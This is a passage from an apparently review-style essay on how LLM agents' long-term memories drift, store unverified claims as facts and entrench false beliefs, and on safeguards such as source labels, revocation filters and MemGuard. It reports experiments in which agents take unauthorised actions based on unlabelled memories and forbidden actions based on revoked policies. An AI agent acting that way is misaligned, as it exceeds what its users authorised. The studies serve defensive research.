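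Error rates also varied by type of claim. Programs stored third-party reports as facts about the user in 39% of cases, procedures from outside sources as standing rules in 34%, and the assistant's suggestions as the user's decisions in 13%.

These rates depend on the benchmark's policy about sources. The policy counts a user's statement as authorisation, but not an assistant's claim or a tool result. A developer would probably want to trust some tools, such as the airline's own booking system, and the paper allows for policies that do. A source label also doesn't show whether a claim is true, since a user can be mistaken and a third-party report can be right.

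### A low upgrade rate can reflect forgetting

The one combination with no upgrades, GPT-5.5 with instructions based on an older version of Mem0, stored none of the 350 claims that the user had not made. It avoided mislabelling them by forgetting them. The upgrade rate is the product of two shares:

$$\text{upgrade rate} = \text{share of claims stored} \times \text{share of stored claims upgraded}$$

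Across all 49 combinations, the programs stored 26.0% of these claims and omitted the other 74%. They upgraded 17.8% of all the claims (about 68% of those they stored) and preserved the source for only 8.2%.

The overall upgrade rate can be misleading. It was 16.4% with instructions not to add information about where a memory came from, and 16.0% with instructions based on LangMem to add a caveat to uncertain or reported information. But the models stored 17% of the claims with the first set and upgraded 96% of those, compared with 34% and 47% with the LangMem-based set. The LangMem-based instructions did much more to preserve the source, but the overall rate was almost the same because the models also stored twice as many claims.

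Forgetting an unconfirmed report may be the right choice. The programs kept 61.5% of the claims when the user had made them, so they took the source into account when deciding what to store, but they recorded it much less consistently. Relying on leaving such claims out is risky because an agent sometimes needs to remember a report or a suggestion, which brings back the problem of storing it as a fact.

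The researchers demonstrated this by marking the claim in the conversation and telling the model to store it. In a third condition, they also told it to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it:

| Instructions | Claims stored | Claims upgraded | Share of stored claims upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store durable, useful information | 25.3% | 21.6% | 85% |
| Also store the marked claim | 83.5% | 55.8% | 67% |
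| Also preserve its source | 82.5% | 9.9% | 12% |

The paper concludes that the main weakness lies in the language models, since they stored some unverified claims as facts even with the best instructions. That is fair for GPT-5.4 mini, which still did this with 29.7% of the claims. But instructions matter a great deal for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose rate fell from 56.3% to 0.6% when the best instructions led it to preserve sources almost perfectly. Ordinary use would be harder, however, because nobody marks the important claims in advance.

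### Acting on claims without a source

In the next experiment, the researchers gave an agent one stored claim and a task that required it, such as filling in the user's home city. If the user had made the claim, the agent was supposed to use it. Otherwise, using it counted as an unauthorised action. Averaged over seven models, the results were:

| What the agent received | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
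|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a label for its source | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The source in words and a label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The two figures in the first row are almost equal because the agent received the same text in both cases. A general warning made it more cautious about every claim, so it also completed fewer legitimate tasks.

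Surprisingly, describing a claim's source helped only a little. Agents often acted on entries that began "A third-party report says", so preserving a claim's original wording doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it properly. The labels worked far better, but some of their advantage may come from the accompanying explanation of what each label permits, which agents given only a description didn't receive.

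Another test covered the whole process, from conversation to action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later acted on them. In between, Qwen3.7-Max identified the message that each entry came from, and a program labelled the entry according to whether the user, the assistant or a tool had produced that message. The agent took an unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%) without labels and in none with them. It completed 139 authorised tasks without labels and 140 with them.

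This is a strong result for one combination of models on one benchmark. The true rate may not be zero, because the 350 cases came from only 50 conversations. By the standard formula for such a sample, a rate of up to about 7% is still plausible. Labels also can't restore claims the model never stored. Gemini omitted 94 of the 350 claims that users had made themselves, which is one reason it completed only 40% of the authorised tasks.

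### Whether combining many entries filters out errors

Tian and colleagues are more optimistic about false entries. They argue that a system can tolerate some invented facts if it builds its picture of the user from many observations, because isolated errors will drop out.

RGMem stores individual facts in a bottom layer and summarises them in higher layers. It summarises an activity only after three mentions, and a broader topic only once it has enough evidence. In one example about travel, three facts about flights, hotels and a museum produce a summary of a London trip. A weekend in Paris is mentioned only once, so it gets no summary. When the model later looks for common themes in the user's travel, it finds London and culture, and drops Paris as an exception.

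A proof in the paper supports the general idea. Suppose that a user either has some trait or doesn't, that each record about it is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and that the system follows the majority of $n$ records. If the errors are independent and $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the probability $\varepsilon_n$ that the majority is wrong satisfies

$$\varepsilon_n \le e^{-n(1-2\varepsilon)^2/2}$$

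The bound shrinks quickly as the number of records grows. But the result depends on both conditions, as some worked cases show:

| Errors in individual records | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 11 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, independent | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 20%, but half the time all records copy one source | 15% | 13% | 11% |
| 60%, independent | 65% | 68% | 75% |

In the second row, the error cannot fall below 10%, however many records there are, because half the time all the records rest on the same piece of evidence, which is wrong in 20% of cases. In the last row, more records make the result worse because most of them are wrong.

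The argument works best for broad traits that a user reveals in many separate conversations. If the model occasionally misreads one conversation, the others will usually correct the mistake. The mistakes in this section are often less random. Models that drop the source of a report tend to do so whenever they store one, and the changes of tense that Panthi and colleagues found all went from temporary to permanent. More records from the same model will repeat such errors rather than correct them.

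Many important facts are also mentioned only once. A user may report an allergy once, and a filter that discards isolated facts would treat it like the weekend in Paris. Tian and colleagues give the example of a user with dozens of records of strength training who switches to gentle exercises after a back injury. An ordinary summary might ignore the injury, so RGMem keeps a separate list of notable exceptions. In a test on part of a benchmark about changing preferences, this raised accuracy on the user's latest preference from 53% to 74%.

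The exceptions weaken the filtering argument. RGMem needs to keep the injury and discard Paris, but each appears once and differs from everything around it, so counting mentions can't separate them. The system would have to check the conversation to see which one the user mentioned.

The filter also doesn't remove the false fact from the memory. For each question, RGMem retrieves the five best-matching facts from the bottom layer as well as the summaries, so uncorroborated errors can still reach the material the agent retrieves, contrary to what Tian and colleagues conclude. The weekend in Paris is still in the bottom layer, and if the user asks for ideas for a romantic weekend, it is likely to be one of the five facts retrieved.

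RGMem's benchmark results support waiting for several mentions before changing a summary. In one test, its accuracy was 65% with a threshold of three and 54% when it updated after every observation. However, these tests measured answer quality, not how many false entries the system filtered out.

A threshold's reliability also depends on how the system counts mentions. Suppose an agent wrongly stores Mark as the user's friend and mentions him in three later conversations, and the user never corrects it. A system that extracts facts from the agent's messages as well as the user's could count three mentions of Mark, all repeating the original mistake.

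## How reuse confirms a false memory

When an agent acts on a false note and records what happened, it can mistake its own repetition of the note for evidence. This can happen even without a rule that counts mentions.

Suppose the agent's notes wrongly list a hotel as dog-friendly. While planning another trip, the agent retrieves the entry, which appears in the prompt among true facts, so it looks up the price and parking but not the dog policy. The hotel's website doesn't mention dogs, which the agent takes to mean there is no restriction. The booking goes through, and the agent writes a new note: "Booked the dog-friendly hotel, no problems." Its memory now holds two entries that agree, and the second seems to come from experience.

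The booking would have gone through whatever the hotel's policy was, so nothing in this sequence tested the claim. But the agent, or anyone else who reads the notes later, can't easily tell that the claim wasn't tested.

*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) distinguishes a hallucination that affects a single answer from *memory confabulation*, in which an agent writes a false belief into memory and keeps acting on it, even though the task description contradicts it every time.

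A false note can also last because the agent avoids whatever would disprove it. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent whose calls to an online service time out several times. The cause may be a temporary limit on requests, but the agent records that the service has failed. In later sessions it doesn't call the service, so it never finds out that the service works.

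The note can also affect how the agent reads contrary evidence. *Ask WhAI* (2025) simulated a medical case in which models played doctors who shared a patient record. It reports that early notes in the record strongly influenced later reasoning, even when new evidence contradicted them, and that hiding those notes reduced the effect.

### Counting one piece of evidence several times

Suppose a note has a 30% chance of being true. The agent recalls it three times and each time treats the recall as fresh evidence that doubles the odds. Bayes' rule gives the effect of evidence *E* on the odds of a claim *H*:

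$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction compares how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. The agent would recall its note equally well in either case, so the correct value is 1 and the odds should stay at 3 to 7. If the agent uses 2 instead, its belief rises with every recall:

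| Recalls | Odds the agent uses | Belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 to 7 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 46% | 30% |
| 2 | 12 to 7 | 63% | 30% |
| 3 | 24 to 7 | 77% | 30% |

Three independent witnesses could justify a belief of 77%, but here the agent has learned nothing. The error also makes the belief harder to correct. Evidence that divides the odds by four would lower a belief of 30% to about 10%, but the inflated belief only to 46%.

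Engineers call this problem *data incest*. In an example from *Social Learning in a Human Society* (2014), a diner gives a restaurant a poor rating, later sees that someone else has done the same, and becomes more confident. If the first rating influenced the second, the apparent confirmation is partly the diner's own opinion. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) illustrates the same problem in groups of LLM agents. A single agent can also have this problem when it rereads its own notes.

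Language models don't normally do this arithmetic when they read their notes, so whether repetition persuades them has to be tested by experiment. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which repeating a statement made the model rate it as more true, but not as more interesting or important. The 2026 paper reports that such effects vary between models.

A model may still double-count two reports even when it knows they share an origin. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models recognised clues about where evidence came from or how reliable it was, but did not always use them. Stating the sources can also make a model discount independent documents. That effect was small, at 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where doubling the odds is 0.69.

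Storing a probability with each note doesn't solve the problem by itself. BeliefMem, the system that Liao and colleagues built, keeps several possible explanations, so the note about the online service might list both a permanent failure and a temporary limit. When new evidence supports an explanation, the system updates its probability *p* by

$$p_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1-p)(1-\Delta)$$

up to a maximum of 0.99, where Δ is the strength of the evidence as judged by a model. New explanations start at 0.7 or higher. If the system took two of the agent's own restatements as evidence of strength 0.7, the probability would rise from 0.7 to 0.91 and then to 0.97. The formula works only if each observation adds something new, and nothing in it checks for this.

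### Copies that crowd out a correction

Repetition can also change an agent's answers by filling the limited space for retrieved notes. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* on four memory systems, using 190 questions from four benchmarks. For each question, they stored the answer to a different question. The system then did nothing more with that answer, retrieved it six times without writing anything, or retrieved it six times and wrote a new version each time. The researchers then added a verified correction and asked the question.

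They measured the borrowed answer's share of the retrieved text, giving more weight to records near the top of the list and to those closest in meaning to the original. By their formula, a single copy in first place among four records would have a share of 0.39. With DeepSeek V4 Flash answering the questions, the results were:

| History | Share before the correction | Final answers that used the old claim | Correct final answers |
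|---|---|---|---|
| Stored once | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98% |
| Retrieved six times | 0.39–0.40 | 0% | 98% |
| Retrieved and rewritten six times | 0.93 | 20–23% | 64–68% |

Retrieval alone therefore changed nothing. The copies caused the damage, and they remained after the writing stopped. The old claim's share was about 0.7 after the correction and stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 through 30 more retrievals without new writes to memory.

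Accuracy fell by 30 to 34 points, but at most 23% of the answers used the old claim. The agent must also have made other mistakes, perhaps because the copies displaced information it needed.

Li and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives all the copies of one claim a single place in the list, removes claims that a verified correction has replaced, and directs the agent to rely on the correction. Averaged over the two histories with repeated retrieval, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0%. When the remedy only grouped the copies and removed outdated claims, which eliminated a wrong answer but did not supply the right one, accuracy was 63.7%, lower than with no remedy.

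The researchers planted the claims and forced the system to write a copy after every retrieval, so the experiment shows the effects of copies but not how often agents write them in normal use.

### Wrong diagnoses after failed attempts

Dixit and colleagues looked for false beliefs in text that agents had written themselves. They studied Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model writes a *reflection* after each failed attempt at a task, with a diagnosis of what went wrong and a new plan. The agent reads the reflection before trying again. Each attempt starts from the beginning with the same task description, so the agent always has the information it needs to notice a mistake about the task.

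The researchers used published logs of GPT-3.5-turbo attempting 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, with up to 15 attempts per task. In 50 of the tasks, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. To find repeated diagnoses, they defined the Reflection Repetition Rate:

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{\text{later reflections that nearly copy an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections after the first}}$$

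A reflection counts as a near copy if its text scores at least 0.85 for similarity to an earlier one, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an agent writes 11 reflections and six of the last ten are near copies, its RRR is 0.6. The researchers call an agent's memory *frozen* when its RRR is 0.5 or higher, as it was in 16 of the 50 tasks.

An agent can also repeat a correct diagnosis, so a high rate doesn't mean that the diagnosis is false. The researchers therefore counted a reflection as confabulated if it didn't mention the task's object. None of the 121 reflections from the 16 frozen tasks mentioned it. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. In other tasks, the reflections named the right destination but the wrong object.

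This test is crude, because a reflection that the agent should have opened the fridge first might be correct without naming the mug, and naming the mug doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis of the failure. Still, it is striking that the reflections never named the right objects, if the researchers identified those objects correctly.

That is uncertain, because they took the objects from the names of the task files. If the files were numbered differently from the logs, they would have compared many reflections with the wrong task. They don't mention checking against the task descriptions that the agent received.

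*MAR* (2025) provides independent evidence that Reflexion can replace one task with another. Its example is a programming problem called "double_the_difference", which asks for the sum of the squares of the positive odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the agent wrote that the function should double the difference between the elements, apparently guessing from the function's name. It then rewrote the whole program to do that. *MAR* calls this a recurring failure, but the example covers only two attempts.

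### Whether repetition slows the agent down

The agent needed an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the frozen tasks and 1.5 to solve the others. Across all 50 tasks, the rank correlation between the RRR and the number of attempts was 0.808, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Some of this correlation comes from how the rate is calculated. The agent writes one reflection per failure, so a task it solves after one failure produces only one reflection, which has nothing to repeat. With an average of 1.5, about half or more of the other tasks must have been like this. In longer runs, each new reflection also has more earlier ones it could match. The rate would therefore tend to rise with the number of attempts even if repetition did no harm.

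Hard tasks could also cause both. An agent that can't do a task keeps failing, often in the same way, and may write the same diagnosis each time because the same thing happened.

To separate these explanations, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 frozen tasks and erased the memory before every attempt. The agent solved two of them in one attempt each, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original logs. It failed all ten allowed attempts at each of the other 14. The researchers conclude that memory had harmed the agent's performance on the two tasks and that the other 14 were too hard for it.

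The evidence for harm is weaker than it looks. The paper's wording suggests that the agent solved the two tasks on its first attempt. If so, erasing the memory can't have been the reason, because Reflexion also starts its first attempt with no reflections. The difference would have to come from chance or some other change between the runs.

The results for the 14 hard tasks are also inconsistent. The paper states that the agent solved none of the 16 tasks in ten attempts with its original memory, but the same table lists solutions to 12 of them within ten attempts, including one after only two. If those numbers are right, the agent did better with its supposedly false reflections than with none. A mismatch between files and logs would also explain this. The study therefore doesn't establish whether repetition makes agents slower.

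The researchers also tried to prevent false diagnoses. One prompt required the agent to quote the step that had failed. In another version, an ordinary program found actions that had had no effect or that the agent had repeated, and listed them in the prompt. The results on the 16 tasks were:

| Condition | Tasks solved in ten attempts | Reflections naming the right object | Average RRR |
|---|---|---|---|
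| Original Reflexion logs | 0 reported, 12 listed | 0 of 121 | 0.64 |
| No memory | 2 | – | – |
| Agent quotes the failed step | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Program lists the failed steps | 3 | 134 of 156 | 0.10 |
| Original method with GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 142 of 142 | 0.53 |

The program's list made the diagnoses much less repetitive, but its prompt also restated the task, which may be why the reflections named the right object. With the newer GPT-4o-mini, the reflections always named the right object even without a remedy. They were still repetitive, though, and the agent solved only two tasks, so remembering the task correctly was evidently not enough to complete it.

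Results were less encouraging on four programming problems from the benchmark HumanEval. A program reported which test had failed and the type of error, but the agent still solved only two of the four problems. The average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44 because the agent solved those two on the first attempt and wrote no reflections for them. On the two problems it failed to solve, RRR rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.

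Dixit and colleagues attribute false diagnoses to feedback that reports only success or failure. This is plausible, since an agent that doesn't know which step failed has to guess. Memory was frozen in 17% of problems in HumanEval, where tests identify specific errors. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where the agent learns only the outcome, the figures were 32% and 82%. But these benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

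### False beliefs in Pokémon

The best-documented case outside a benchmark comes from a video game. In 2025 Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue on a live stream. His program summarised the agent's actions every 100 turns and compressed those summaries every 1,000 turns. The agent also kept a list of goals.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, he wants a special tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. According to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the agent treated the tea as necessary at several points and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or give it to the guard.

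The report describes a wider problem, *context poisoning*, in which false information about the game state gets into the goals, the summary and other parts of the context. This could take a very long time to undo, and the agent could become fixed on impossible goals. It once planned to walk in and out of a house to try to make a guard move.

The report doesn't trace the mistake about the tea through individual notes, so it is unclear how much the memory contributed. The model knew about the tea from its training and could have made the same mistake anew each time. For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several errors of this kind. This suggests training was an important source of the false beliefs, even if the notes helped preserve them.

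Every 25 turns, another instance of Gemini read the same context and checked it for hallucinations. The report lists this reviewer among the causes of the fixations. If a reviewer reads the same false summary as the agent, its agreement shouldn't count as further evidence.

Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes a related mistake. Claude escaped from a cave by letting all its Pokémon faint, which returned it to a nearby Pokémon Center. It wrongly concluded that it had made its way through the cave and deleted all its notes about the place, though it still needed them.

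### When a false memory fades

False memories don't always grow stronger with use. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one error in each of 144 simulated conversations and followed it for the next 12 turns. They kept only the conversations in which the error had reached the memory, about 120 for each of two small models, and compared each with a version that had no error.

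One turn after the error, the share of answers containing the false claim was 58 percentage points higher than without it for Qwen2.5-7B and 64 points higher for OLMo3-7B. After 12 turns, the differences were 4 and 7 points. The error lasted longer in the memory than in the answers, and asking about it directly could bring it back. An agent can therefore seem to have recovered from a mistake only because nobody has asked about it.

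The type of memory also mattered. The error gradually disappeared from a store that a model rewrote after every turn, but it mostly remained in an append-only store, which kept each turn as a separate entry. Rewriting can lose a false claim for the same reasons it loses a true one, while an append-only store keeps both.

The models in these conversations only talked and never acted on what they had stored, so there was little chance for reuse to confirm a false claim. The errors were also planted, so the results don't show how often a model's own inventions survive. Few studies follow a single invented claim from the first note through many later actions, so nobody has good estimates of how often reuse strengthens such a claim and how often it fades.

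Outside feedback can correct a false note if it reaches the agent and bears on the claim. In the *Ask WhAI* simulations, the LLM agents playing doctors revised their beliefs most reliably when a moderator or a prompt pointed out a contradiction. Liao and colleagues planted false conclusions in ALFWorld memories and then supplied new observations, some of them misleading. BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many of the false conclusions as a memory that stored only one conclusion per item.

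A correction must also reach every place where the false claim appears. Three turns after planting an error, Xiao and colleagues repaired the memory in one version of the conversation, the dialogue in another, and both in a third. Repairing the dialogue removed 27.5% of the error's remaining effect, repairing the memory removed 70.2%, and repairing both removed 98.3%. If the family with the dog reports that the hotel turned them away, the agent should correct the original entry and every later note that calls the hotel dog-friendly.

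## What keeps drift in check

A false claim is hard to remove once several notes repeat it, so most proposed safeguards control what enters the memory and what the agent later retrieves. Lam and colleagues combine several of these controls in the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM) framework. In this design, a separate program handles every read and write, so the agent never accesses its memory directly.

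### The design by Lam and colleagues

When the agent proposes new entries, the program compares them with a set of protected core facts and rejects them if they contradict those facts. The rule for writing is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} \cup G(\Delta M,\, M_{\text{core}})$$

$$G(\Delta M,\, M_{\text{core}}) = \begin{cases} \Delta M & \text{if } \Delta M \text{ does not contradict } M_{\text{core}} \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

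Here $M_{t-1}$ is the memory before the update and $M_t$ is the memory after it. The set $\Delta M$ contains the entries the agent proposes, $M_{\text{core}}$ contains the protected facts, and $G$ is the gate. The symbol $\cup$ means the program adds whatever the gate returns to the existing memory, and $\varnothing$ means it adds nothing.

The program also keeps a log of raw observations, which it can add to but never change. From time to time it replays this log in the background and corrects memory entries that no longer match it. The theorem that drift stays bounded depends on these corrections.

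When the agent needs information, the program finds the entries closest in meaning to the query. It then removes any that the current user has no permission to read and any that have gone unused for too long. To measure disuse, it gives each entry a weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last used the entry successfully, $\eta$ sets the speed of the decay and $\kappa$ its shape. If $\eta$ is 30 days, $\kappa$ is 1 and the minimum weight is 0.2, an entry drops out of retrieval after 48 days without use.

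### Weaknesses in each part

The gate stops only falsehoods that contradict a protected fact. A note that a hotel accepts dogs contradicts no protected fact, so the gate would admit it even if it were false. The gate would also admit every step of the spicy-food example, because someone who likes mildly spicy food could love very spicy food.

The gate can also reject a true change. If the store protects the user's address as 14 Mill Road, an update saying the user has moved to number 41 counts as a contradiction. Lam and colleagues call this knowledge ossification. By their formula, one contradiction also blocks every entry proposed with it, so if an agent submitted the new address with nine other entries, the gate would reject all ten.

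Taken literally, the write rule describes an append-only store, in which everything in $M_{t-1}$ carries over unchanged. It therefore can't represent a merge that shortens an entry or drops its condition, and this kind of rewriting causes most semantic drift. A gate against semantic drift would have to compare each rewritten entry with the version it replaces and with the evidence behind both.

Correcting the memory against the log works only if the model reads the log accurately. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, a model sometimes answered wrongly even when given every relevant conversation. Repairing a memory is probably harder than answering questions, because the model isn't told which entry to doubt.

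The log may also contain the agent's own false statements. If the agent wrongly wrote "Booked the dog-friendly hotel, no problems", the log is an accurate record of what it wrote, but a model that treats the whole log as true would take the entry as evidence for the false claim. The log therefore has to separate what the agent observed from what it stated.

The age filter has a similar weakness, because it counts from the last use. The accounting agent's nine-call workaround would count as recent for as long as the agent kept using it, while a peanut allergy the user mentioned once could drop out of retrieval within two months. Lam and colleagues also want each entry to carry a cryptographic signature from a trusted source. Signatures would help against outsiders, but the agent's own mistakes would also have valid ones.

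### Which kinds of drift each remedy reaches

SSGM brings together remedies that researchers have mostly tested separately. They differ in which kinds of drift they can reach:

| Remedy | Semantic drift | Procedural drift | Hallucination drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep raw episodes | Strong: the original wording survives | Partial: avoids bad lessons but preserves bad habits | Partial: the record includes the agent's own false statements |
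| Write less often | Partial: fewer chances to lose a detail | Partial: the model can compare several examples | Weak: one write is enough to store a falsehood |
| Check before admission | Partial: only if the check uses the original evidence | Partial: catches failing skills but not slow ones | Partial: misses many plausible claims |
| Label sources | Weak | Weak | Strong, if the label is correct and the agent uses it |

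Keeping raw episodes has worked best against distorted lessons. On ALFWorld, agents did better with all their logs than with any of the lessons tested. Similarly, the program can protect a user's rules during compaction by keeping them in a separate list. A saved history is less useful when the agent has no reason to open it.

Raw records also need to show the order of events. *MoM* (2026) compared ways of storing facts that changed over time, using questions about one fact at a time. Mem0 answered 30% to 45% correctly, depending on the length of the history. An agent that retrieved the unprocessed facts answered 71% to 86% correctly, and adding tags that showed their order raised this to between 90% and 94%. None of these methods correctly answered more than 17% of the questions that required several linked facts.

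Writing to memory less often lets the model compare several examples before it generalises, which improved accuracy on the grid puzzles used by Zhang and colleagues. The content of each write may matter just as much. According to the study's project page, *Useful memories become faulty*, a memory that combined lessons from all earlier tasks accumulated over-general entries about five times as fast as one built only from the current task.

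How well a check catches bad entries before they enter memory depends on what it compares them with. Testing a skill on held-out tasks removes some harmful skills, but a slow method that works will still pass. Checking a claim against the conversation is also unreliable, since models approved more than half of the unsupported entries in Liu and Zhao's tests. Xiong and colleagues point out that the results of later tasks can serve as quality labels without extra labeling work, which would help with skills more than with facts that no task tests.

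Source labels prevented most unauthorised actions in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. *LatticeMind* (2026) found a related effect when it removed role names such as "authoritative source" from the prompt, which lowered the scores of the memory systems used for comparison by 8 to 15 points. Developers can apply a simple version of this labelling by hand. AAIF's *Agent memory* recommends keeping approved instructions, lasting information and temporary notes apart, because a single file tends to mix guidance with speculation.

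None of the four remedies makes an agent try a better method. The accounting agent could keep accurate logs, write to memory rarely, pass every check and label every source, and still never open the reporting tool.

### Resisting errors and accepting changes

A safeguard that makes a memory harder to corrupt also tends to make it harder to update. Researchers call this the *stability-plasticity dilemma*. An append-only store can add a user's new address without losing the old one, but the agent may then retrieve either.

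Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when the facts reverse. In their simulated tasks, the tool that works for each kind of job changes without warning. TEPA, their memory system, groups entries by subject and moves an entry to an archive once enough new evidence contradicts it. The agent no longer retrieves archived entries, but people can still inspect them. Success rates during the full reversal were:

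| Memory | Simulated tools | Tools working on real files | User preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% | 83.7% |
| Append-only | 21.0% | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% |

TEPA without revocation scored 21.1% on the simulated tools, so the archive made the difference. Append-only memory performed well while the old tools still worked. By the paper's reasoning, it does worse than no memory when

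$$p \times f > b$$

where $p$ is the chance of retrieving the outdated entry, $f$ is the chance that the agent follows it, and $b$ is the benefit from entries that are still correct. If an agent retrieves an outdated entry 60% of the time and follows it half of those times, it loses 30 percentage points, which the rest of the memory would have to make up.

These scores overstate what TEPA would achieve in an ordinary agent. In all three tests, a fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model, and the researchers supplied a clear subject for every entry. TEPA also beat a version that was given the exact timing of rule changes and cleared its memory then (81.2%), so removing old entries can't explain its whole lead. On preferences, the paper's statistical test found no overall difference between TEPA and having no memory, so revocation prevented harm there but didn't make the memory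 useful.

TEPA's rule for revoking an entry shows how a system can balance stability and learning. If later evidence has supported an entry $s$ times and contradicted it $c$ times, TEPA estimates its validity as

$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+c+2}$$

TEPA revokes the entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an entry with ten supporting observations would survive 24 contradictions, which is far too slow after a real change. TEPA therefore also revokes an entry when its recent success rate falls below 34%, provided it has at least three outcomes. If only the last three outcomes count, two failures are enough to revoke the entry.

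Waiting for repeated contradictions before updating a memory makes sense when the evidence is a failed action, since actions can fail for many reasons, but less so when a user says they have moved. In a test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash that stated each new fact directly, keeping only the newest value scored 89%, the same as TEPA, while append-only memory scored 58%.

But keeping the newest value did as badly as append-only memory in the tool tests, where the system stored only successful experiences. The agent kept following the old entry and failing, so it never had a success that could replace that entry. Reuse can also entrench a workflow in this way, which would be hard to detect in a store that records only successes.

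### Why deletion can help where rewriting harms

Deletion and rewriting both remove information, but deletion leaves the remaining entries unchanged. An agent has to ask for an address if a program has deleted a doubtful one, but has no reason to ask if a merge has changed it to another plausible address. This fits the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which a model that could delete lessons but not edit them did much better than one that could do both. They call for models that can consolidate experience without overwriting the evidence behind it.

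Deleting an entry permanently is still risky, because the new information that contradicts it may be wrong. *MoM* tested this with 140 sequences in which an error replaced a correct value and the user later said the new value was wrong without repeating the old one. The system restored the correct value every time if it had kept earlier versions and never if it had deleted them. Rereading the raw history recovered 97.9% of the values when the retraction came immediately after the error and 92.0% when it came after 32 unrelated items. A system can therefore hide an old entry from the agent but keep it for repair.

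Outdated memories need to be filtered out of retrieval, not just marked as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave memory products an old company policy and its replacement, then asked agents to make a decision that the new policy forbade. Two of the configurations, Graphiti and a version of Mem0 with its usual filter switched off, marked the old policy as revoked but still returned it, ranked above the new one. Agents took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials, but never did so when the researchers filtered out revoked entries.

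The agents received only the text of each policy, without its date or status, so they had little basis for choosing correctly. Telling them to disregard superseded facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%. The result is therefore evidence about retrieval more than about the models' judgement.

Many products also failed to detect the change. When Shen and colleagues supplied the policies as ordinary text, Zep recorded the revocation in six of nine scenarios and Graphiti in four. Mem0, LangMem and Cognee recorded none, although the paper on Mem0 describes deleting contradicted memories.

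Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks retrieved entries for conflicts and withholds the older one. In their tests with policies supplied as ordinary text, it also withheld 22 of 132 current facts. An earlier version treated the top-ranked entry as the newest when it had no dates. On one system, this made it withhold the current policy, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both entries and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

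### Combined safeguards and what they cost

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test of several safeguards together. After each task, a model scores the attempt on whether it succeeded, whether evidence supports the result, whether the actions were valid and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere. MemGuard stores these scores with the resulting memory entry and uses them when it retrieves entries, merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and archives old material.

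The researchers tested it with four models on four benchmarks of command-line, programming and web tasks, and it had the best score in all 16 combinations. With Qwen-3.5-Plus, the averages across the four benchmarks were:

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| No memory | 56.0% |
| MemGuard without later upkeep | 60.6% |
| MemGuard without checks at admission | 61.5% |
| A simpler memory that only checks new entries | 62.2% |
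| Full MemGuard | 65.3% |

Later upkeep therefore added about three to five points, and checks at admission added nearly four. The upkeep also limited the damage from bad checks. In a sample of 800 decisions, the checking model wrongly accepted 60 attempts and wrongly rejected 64. MemGuard kept 38 of the 60 wrongly accepted attempts out of active use. Twelve of the other 22 influenced a later action and six preceded a failure.

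These benchmarks measure success, not drift, but one experiment tested memory systems on 2,294 software issues in chronological order. MemGuard and an older system, ReasoningBank, solved the same share of issues in the first fifth, but MemGuard was 5.9 percentage points ahead in the last fifth. This gap is consistent with ReasoningBank's memory deteriorating, although MemGuard may simply have learned more. Each system had only two runs.

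Agents with MemGuard used only 2% to 3% more tokens per task than agents without memory, and took about 5% to 6% longer. The checks and upkeep added 4,000 to 5,800 tokens, but agents completed tasks in fewer steps. A business with short, simple tasks would have fewer steps to save, so its relative overhead could be higher.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens before an agent takes an action it can't undo. It treats a new entry as a draft until the entry passes checks on its evidence, date, conflicts and sources. It can block a refund or an outgoing email while a relevant draft is pending. It also records which entries came from which others, so retracting a claim removes or flags everything that depends on it. If the family reports that the hotel refused their dog, MemTX could find the later notes that called it dog-friendly.

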